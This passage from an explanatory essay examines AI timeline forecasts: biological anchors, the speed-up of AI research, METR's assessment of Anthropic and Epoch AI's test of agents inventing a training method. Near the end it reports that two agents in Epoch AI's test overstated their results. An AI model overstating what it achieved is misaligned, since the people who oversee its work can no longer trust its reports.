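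An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or 4.2, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that takes 21 months, so uplift would reach the required level in May 2028.

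The required level matters less here, since raising it from 20 to the full model's 32 adds less than four months. But the starting uplift is now much harder to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on METR's second trial with programmers, while an April survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With his other estimates unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives 44 months, and 4 gives 13 months.

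The group found it surprising and somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same few people chose the settings for each one, and all three use the same forecast of how quickly effective compute will grow.

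## What did forecasts based on computing power get right and wrong?

A forecaster can estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system and work out when somebody could pay for it, instead of extending a trend in what AI systems can do. The best-known forecast of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Open Philanthropy had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She released her answer as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux", but its median of about 2050 soon became a standard reference point.

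Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when someone could afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect if many copies of it ran. Developers who can afford the computation may still lack data or run into unexpected problems, but they may also find a cheaper way to build transformative AI. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out.

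### How much computation would training take?

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so Cotra started from the human brain. Her central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, since the software of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain. She then estimated the cost of training with this formula:

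training computation = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much as a person does in one second. D is the number of training examples, which she estimated from the size of the model. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience, in seconds, that it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If the model is learning to predict the next word, H may be about a second. If it is learning to run research projects, H could be years. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity, because it describes the tasks a finished system can do.)

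With F at 10^16, D at about 10^13 and a horizon of one second, training takes 10^29 operations. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds (just over eight hours), it takes 3 × 10^33. Cotra's own medians are about ten times higher, probably because she multiplied whole probability distributions instead of single best guesses.

She considered the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses. She then added three more, based on a human lifetime, the genome and evolution.

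A brain working for 32 years performs about 10^24 operations. Cotra raised this figure by several powers of ten, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another reason was that training the game-playing system AlphaStar had taken about 10^23 operations and cost roughly $1 million. If transformative AI didn't need much more than that, some company would probably have built it already.

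To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, she assumed that our typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. If 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, each performing 10^4 operations per second, the total over 10^16 seconds is 10^41 operations.

| Hypothesis | What determines the requirement | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
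| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers in the model as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
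| None of these | More than any of the others | | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. Added from the top row down, they pass 50% in the medium-horizon row, which puts her overall median near 10^35 FLOP. That is roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, more than GPT-3 used.

### When could someone afford it?

Cotra expected three trends to close this gap. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. She also limited each trend. For example, she assumed spending couldn't exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest country, based on projects such as the one that built the atomic bomb.

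According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's forecast gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080, and in 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

### Three times the expected growth

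Much of the forecast has held up. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (February 2026), Alexander points out that AI has improved mainly through more computation, as Cotra assumed, and that her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much.

Her big mistake was about effective compute. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data put the actual growth at 10.7-fold, made up of a 3.6-fold increase in computation and a threefold improvement in algorithms. The time needed to close a gap is

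years = orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly growth)

Starting in 2020, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would therefore take until 2042 at the expected rate (21.6 years) and until 2032 at the observed rate (11.7 years). Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by 30% to 40% a year. If only that input changes, from 30% a year to a tripling every year, the wait falls from 21.6 years to 13.

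The expected growth rate, a factor of 3.6 a year, is approximate and may be too high. It puts the median in 2042, ten years earlier than Cotra did. The rates she assumed after 2025 combine to a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, much closer to her median. If 2.5 is the fairer figure, she underestimated growth by even more than Alexander's comparison suggests.

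### One study of image classifiers

Cotra had very little evidence about algorithms. Her main source was the OpenAI study that Davidson also used in his semi-informative priors. For that study, Hernandez and Brown took image classifiers (programs that label pictures) from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, a leading classifier of 2012. The computing power needed fell by a factor of 44 over those seven years, which means it halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year.

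She then lowered this rate. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on image classification, but nobody could work directly on the efficiency of a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that this adjustment was uncertain, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her forecast.

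The adjustment went in the wrong direction, but it accounts for only about a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. The other two thirds come from the study's own estimate, because 70% a year is far below threefold a year.

Hernandez and Brown measured how little computing power newer programs needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs by about a factor of ten between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the ways to reduce computing power. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, but a forecast of transformative AI depends on progress on hard tasks.

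The threefold figure is also uncertain, because the quality of algorithms is much harder to measure than the number of operations. Some critics think Epoch AI's method doesn't distinguish making existing models cheaper from making new ones better.

### Crox's recalculation

In 2023 Davidson published a model that extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), two of his main results are that going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute, and that this takes three years in the median simulation. In the original version, full automation of the economy came in about 2040.

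In 2025 John Crox updated the model with newer data. Alexander reports that with Epoch AI's growth figures it gives AGI in 2030, which matches what many forecasters now expect. But Crox made two changes, and the growth figures account for only part of the shift:

| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original ones | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
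| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox averaged over faster and slower scenarios and got a forecast of 2030. To get the lower compute requirement, he estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then used Davidson's assumptions to work out how much more effective compute it would take to automate all of them. This cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data and that anything from 1% to 10% seemed possible. The measured growth rates alone bring the forecast forward by about five years, and the rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% guess.

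### How the critics have fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, argued in 2021 that the method was unsound. Earlier estimates of this kind included one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky didn't trust the biological comparisons, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also gave a reason to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones in the meantime.

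He was right that Cotra's date was too late, but so far this is mainly because existing methods improved faster than she expected. The best candidate for a new approach is reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and use extra computation while working on an answer. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain Cotra's error.

Another writer replied the same month that Alexander was being too generous. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement must therefore have come from something Cotra's model didn't count. This is a fair point in Yudkowsky's favour, although training computation still matters.

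The same writer rejected Alexander's defence of the weighted average. Alexander had argued that the strangest hypotheses hardly matter because the high and low ones cancel out, leaving the sensible middle one. The writer compared this to an economist whose growth forecast allows for the return of Christ at one end and the arrival of generous aliens at the other. Those possibilities might well cancel out, but their inclusion would still make a prime minister doubt the rest of the forecast.

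Rough estimates can work when each input is roughly right. If five numbers are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. But if one number is off by a factor of a million, the other errors are too small to cancel it. This is a good objection to treating the average as evidence that the middle hypothesis is correct. Still, the nematodes that critics mock had nothing to do with the error in the growth rate.

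The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the complicated model mostly restated one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper for decades. Alexander disagrees, because AGI now seems likely to arrive before that assumption matters much. The most useful criticism of the report turned out to be Nostalgebraist's passing remark that its forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

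Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, came closest to the current view. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he changed several of Cotra's inputs and got a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI. He expected faster algorithmic progress than she did, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used fixed values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, instead of ranges that could change over time.

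Some of the report's defenders valued it for something other than its median. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but he thought the method was useful for setting limits on the date, as the title of his *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* indicates. The report has done better by this standard. It estimates when a brute-force approach becomes affordable, so an earlier arrival by a cheaper route wouldn't contradict it. But a limit on how late AI might arrive isn't much help to someone who needs to know the earliest it could arrive.

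In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Kokotajlo called it "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines", but argued that Cotra had overestimated how much computing power training would require. When he put his own inputs into her spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky later objected that if the same method can give either 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with an intuition and picking inputs to match. Kokotajlo agreed that intuition played a central part, but said that working through the model had also changed his own intuition.

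### Which inputs matter?

A sensitivity analysis can show how much freedom a model allows. The forecaster changes one input at a time and sees how far the answer moves. For the simple calculation with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6-fold a year, the results are:

| Input changed | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6 |
| Requirement ten times higher | 23.4 |
| Computation grows 3.6-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold | 17.9 |
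| Algorithms improve threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold | 13.1 |
| Requirement at the short-horizon median | 14.4 |
| Requirement at the long-horizon median | 27.0 |

Alexander suggests that a formal analysis of this kind might have revealed how important algorithms were, but that depends on the range of values tested. Cotra considered improvements of roughly 26% to 41% a year, and the difference between those rates changes the forecast by less than two years. Algorithms would have ranked among the least important inputs in an analysis limited to that range. Cotra would have had to test a range that included 200% a year to find the problem, and a single study of image classifiers gave her little reason to choose one that wide.

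The table also shows that the training requirement matters more than Alexander suggests. He says the differences between horizons are barely noticeable over twelve orders of magnitude. But the medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is more than twelve years of growth at the expected rate and almost seven years at the observed rate.

### A requirement nobody has tested

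The growth rates could be checked within five years, but the amount of computation that transformative AI requires is still unknown. Starting from 10^23 in 2020 and growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would be a little under 10^30 by the end of 2026. That is above the median of the lifetime estimate but below the medians of the other five. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, its absence counts somewhat against the lifetime estimate, which is the lowest, but is almost no evidence about the rest.

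Under Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, a model trained with quick feedback may still learn to carry out long projects. Systems trained largely to predict the next word can now do work that takes people days, which is, if anything, evidence for the hypothesis. Alexander thinks METR's results already rule out the shortest horizons, since AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI, but this treats the length of the tasks a model can do as the same thing as how quickly it gets feedback in training.

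In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a problem that David Schneider-Joseph had found in Cotra's comparison between brains and machines. Cotra had estimated how much less efficient AI was than the brain by looking at how other inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, but she needed an estimate specific to the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms improve threefold a year, twenty years should change the computing power required by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

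Replacing the old growth rates with the observed ones therefore doesn't make the model reliable. Alexander is impressed that the corrected version gives about the same date as today's forecasters, but nobody yet knows whether those forecasters are right. At the observed rate, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon median in about 2031, the long-horizon median in about 2035 and the evolution median in about 2038. Even those dates assume that growth continues at its recent pace. Crox doubted that it would do so much beyond 2030, when a single leading company's data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

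## What changes when AI does part of the research?

Extending a trend assumes that its causes will stay the same. For most of the history of AI, people did nearly all the research. If AI systems now do part of it, each improvement can help the next one arrive sooner, and how fast people built today's systems becomes a poor guide to how soon better ones will follow.

Suppose AGI is six years of work away at the old pace. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast and the multiplier stays at 1.7, the work takes 6 ÷ 1.7, or about 3.5 years. If the multiplier starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, the work finished after t years, counted in years at the old pace, is

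1.7 × (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2

This reaches 6 after about 1.8 years. Longer distances make the contrast sharper:

| Work left, at the old pace | Steady multiplier of 1.7 | Multiplier starts at 1.7 and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 12 years | 7.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 24 years | 14.1 years | 3.4 years |

In the last column, quadrupling the distance to AGI delays its expected arrival by only a little over a year and a half. The forecast depends mostly on whether the multiplier will keep growing, and a few months of data can't show that. A multiplier that doubles every year rises only from 1.7 to 2.0 in three months, and nobody can yet measure a difference that small.

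The multiplier may not keep growing, because faster research uses up the easy improvements faster. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and the first generation takes a year to build. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes just under seven. But if each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows even though research keeps getting faster. Nobody knows with any confidence which case is closer to the truth for AI.

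### Steps that AI leaves as slow as before

Suppose researchers spend six weeks of a ten-week project planning, programming and analysing results, and the other four waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If AI makes the researchers' own work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 weeks, so it runs about 2.2 times as fast. Even if their work took no time, the experiments would still take four weeks, so the project could run at most 2.5 times as fast.

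The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel computers in 1967, and people now call the general formula Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster it makes that share.

Amdahl's law assumes that the experiments stay the same. In practice, researchers with more time can get more out of the same chips, for example by catching a bug before a run starts or by testing an idea on a smaller model first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that allows for this. In Greenblatt's model, progress in AI software is proportional to

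labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where compute is the computing power available for research. For the same amount of compute, the two formulas give these speed-ups:

| Researchers' own work becomes | Amdahl's law, with 60% of the time affected | Greenblatt's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as fast | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 times as fast | 2.5 | 12.6 |

The formulas give nearly the same results when AI helps a little, so we can't tell from experience with modest help which one is right. Their results differ for very large speed-ups, which are the ones that matter for forecasts of runaway progress.

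### Labour uplift and research acceleration

Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers get done with AI than without it. Research acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is overall. Acceleration is usually much smaller than uplift because progress also depends on computing power.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much labour uplift it would take to double the overall pace. In Epoch AI's figures, for example, computation grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which is a factor of (3.6 × 3)², or about 117. If computation still grows 3.6-fold, algorithms have to improve about 32-fold in a year, which used to take a little over three years. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must run about two and a half to three times as fast, and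 she uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.

Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour uplift has to be between 4 and 9, the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Cotra then raises her estimate to about 10, because the remaining improvements are harder to find after several months of faster progress. She calls this very uncertain.

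Giving every researcher nine assistants wouldn't produce an uplift of 10, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition. An uplift of 4 means that the company would be just as happy with no AI and employees who did four hours of work every hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely at the time that Anthropic's AI was giving its staff even that much uplift.

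Estimates of actual labour uplift vary widely. In METR's survey, the median answer was that AI made people three times as fast, but the same people put the increase in the *value* of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that, if each line of code is as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In October, Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 12, close to the 10 that Cotra had calculated.

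### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on research acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no money.

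METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
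| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that the best models now get nearly full marks on many of Anthropic's tests, and that good scores on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

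The result also depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

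METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, but thinks other factors contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

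The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to state that they depended on redacted evidence, much of which it says had several plausible interpretations. Readers can see roughly where the figure of 1.9 comes from, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the 80%.

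There are some reasons to trust METR's account. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also reported that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

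Anthropic had reached a similar estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, though the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

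Anthropic's safety policy uses the threshold of 2 to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

### The AI Futures Project's response

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Treating the causes of the doubling as factors that multiply gives roughly the same number, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

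Less than three months earlier, the group's own model had given a probability of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings (the most aggressive), that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It used several methods:

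| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
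| The group's existing model, keeping only the simulations that match 1.7 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. For this method, the group gives dates in July and September, one of which ignores uncertainty in the settings, but the difference is small. The fourth method gives December if the self-reports are accurate, and July if AI was doing hardly any of the work a year earlier. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can sustain runaway progress without more chips.

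Unlike the others, the last method models how automation speeds up further automation. The group ran its old model many times with different settings and kept only the simulations that reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026. Half of these had a SAR by February 2027. When the group also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because AI's contribution then had to grow more slowly than in most of the simulations that matched the November figure alone.

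This works well for a measurement known to be right, but METR's is uncertain. Suppose METR would be ten times as likely to reach its estimate if the true acceleration due to AI were at least 1.7 than if it were lower. Someone who started with a 4% probability that it was at least 1.7 should then move to about 29%. They could reasonably go higher if they concluded that the old model was wrong to give only 4%. The group did look for mistakes in that model but reached no firm conclusion.

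How surprising the measurement is also depends on which estimate one uses. If the overall acceleration is 1.4 and AI causes 80% of it, AI contributes a factor of 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. So with the other developers' models included, METR's data are close to Greenblatt's forecast.

The authors now all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who had expected it earliest, previously gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They say METR's report was the largest reason for the change, and several methods in the table also rely on data from Anthropic, so their similar dates aren't six independent forecasts.

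The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland and his co-authors want companies to choose a substantial slowdown, and some people inside the companies agree. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September, while METR's assessment was under way.

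### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

The blogger Karthik Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help.

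He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more chips to test their ideas. With experimental compute on trend, tripling the speed of software progress takes a labour uplift of 3^(1 ÷ 0.55), or about 7.4. The required uplift falls to 4.2 if researchers have twice as much compute as the trend would give them, and to 3 if compute rises in proportion to labour. In that last case, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

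Forecasts need to separate labour uplift from growth in experimental compute. Better AI can raise labour uplift again next year at little cost, while a further increase in experimental compute requires more chips, more money or less computing power for customers. The distinction matters even if the company bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, although it may then be fair to credit AI for the past year's gains from those chips.

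Tadepalli also doubts the self-reports. The uplift of 12 came from informal polls in which Anthropic's staff answered with emoji in a workplace chat, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Tadepalli tested a lower figure of 7 by asking what a company should be willing to give up for it. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 7 makes software progress about 2.9 times as fast (7^0.55). A company would have to lose 91% of its experimental compute to slow down by the same factor. Or, if it takes four times as many researchers to do twice as much work, the company would have to lose 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's staff wouldn't accept either trade.

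OpenAI asked its researchers about trades of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, that is an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not much larger.

His comparison probably understates the total, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant. The OpenAI answers measure the gain from replacing it with something better and leave out what researchers gained from GPT-5.2 itself. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is much too wide for this omission to explain. The answers are also guesses about a hypothetical trade, and METR's 2025 trial showed that experienced programmers can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time.

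Another possible cause has little to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of short posts begun that year, points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps training its models to reason gave Anthropic the same one-time benefit about a year later.

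If so, its progress should continue in a straight line at the new rate. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is compatible with part of this explanation. Its guess about the present conflicts with the explanation, but the evidence behind that guess is redacted. In the six-year example, the disagreement is between a wait of 3.5 years and a wait of 1.8 years.

Google's recent progress is some indirect evidence that AI help is not yet decisive in research. If it were, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling ahead, and Tadepalli had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to do so. Instead, Google DeepMind's newest models caught up with theirs on public tests, even though Google's results on automating research look more modest than Anthropic's. Tadepalli concedes that OpenAI and Anthropic may still be ahead in models they haven't released.

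### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of measurement. Language models learn to predict text during pretraining, before they learn to reason or follow instructions. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A model has a perplexity of 2 if it typically gives the correct next word a 50% chance, and 4 if it typically gives it a 25% chance.

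OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same collection of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. Under standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as computation and data increase, we would expect the decline to slow.

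gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research all at once and use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

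At the new rate, the value falls as much in nine months as it did in more than five years at the old rate. Two years' worth of ideas could explain that only if the old rate was unusually low, but gw's argument implies that it was, since the baseline includes the years when pretraining was stuck. A speedup caused by accumulated ideas should fade once they run out, while one caused by AI should continue. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

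Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and made the same point, although he considers loss an excellent predictor of how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

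The sudden change in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two broader indices of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis that METR's researchers proposed on 5 December to explain this. Models may differ in how much they benefit from producing more text while answering, so better prediction needn't raise their scores proportionally. Until somebody tests this hypothesis, a forecaster shouldn't treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in progress towards AGI.

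### Can AI find the important ideas?

Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and making small improvements, and AI is already good at some of this. Toby Ord doubts that this is enough. Researchers also have to notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new approaches, and he said in July 2026 that AI hadn't yet shown it could do this. If AGI requires such a breakthrough, automating the rest would bring researchers to the difficult problem sooner but wouldn't necessarily help them solve it.

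Amdahl's law applies here too. If ordinary work accounts for five of the remaining six years and the search for a new idea for one, making the ordinary work ten times as fast cuts the total to a year and a half. If the search accounts for five years and ordinary work for one, the same speedup only cuts the total to 5.1 years. Ord doesn't claim to know which split is right, and he can't rule out very rapid self-improvement. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that AI can find ideas that people had missed for decades, but people had already chosen the problems and stated exactly what would count as a solution.

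*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can invent a useful research method. Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave the same kind of problem to AI agents that hadn't seen the paper, along with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and compared their best inventions with the human one.

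GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results, which is a problem for anyone hoping to hand research over to them. Two newer models did better but didn't fully match the human method, even though they already had information about it.

The test was demanding because researchers publish the ideas that work, so the agents had to match a successful result from a field in which many people try things that fail. Most human teams might also have fallen short with the same budget. The test also covered only one technique, so the scores are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on others.

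The results don't contradict METR's either, because Epoch AI tested agents working alone, while METR measured a company where people still direct the research. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions by itself. AI may therefore be speeding up research a good deal while still being some way from replacing the researchers. For a forecast of a SAR in 2027 to be correct, AI would have to close that gap within about a year.

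### From AI research to everything else

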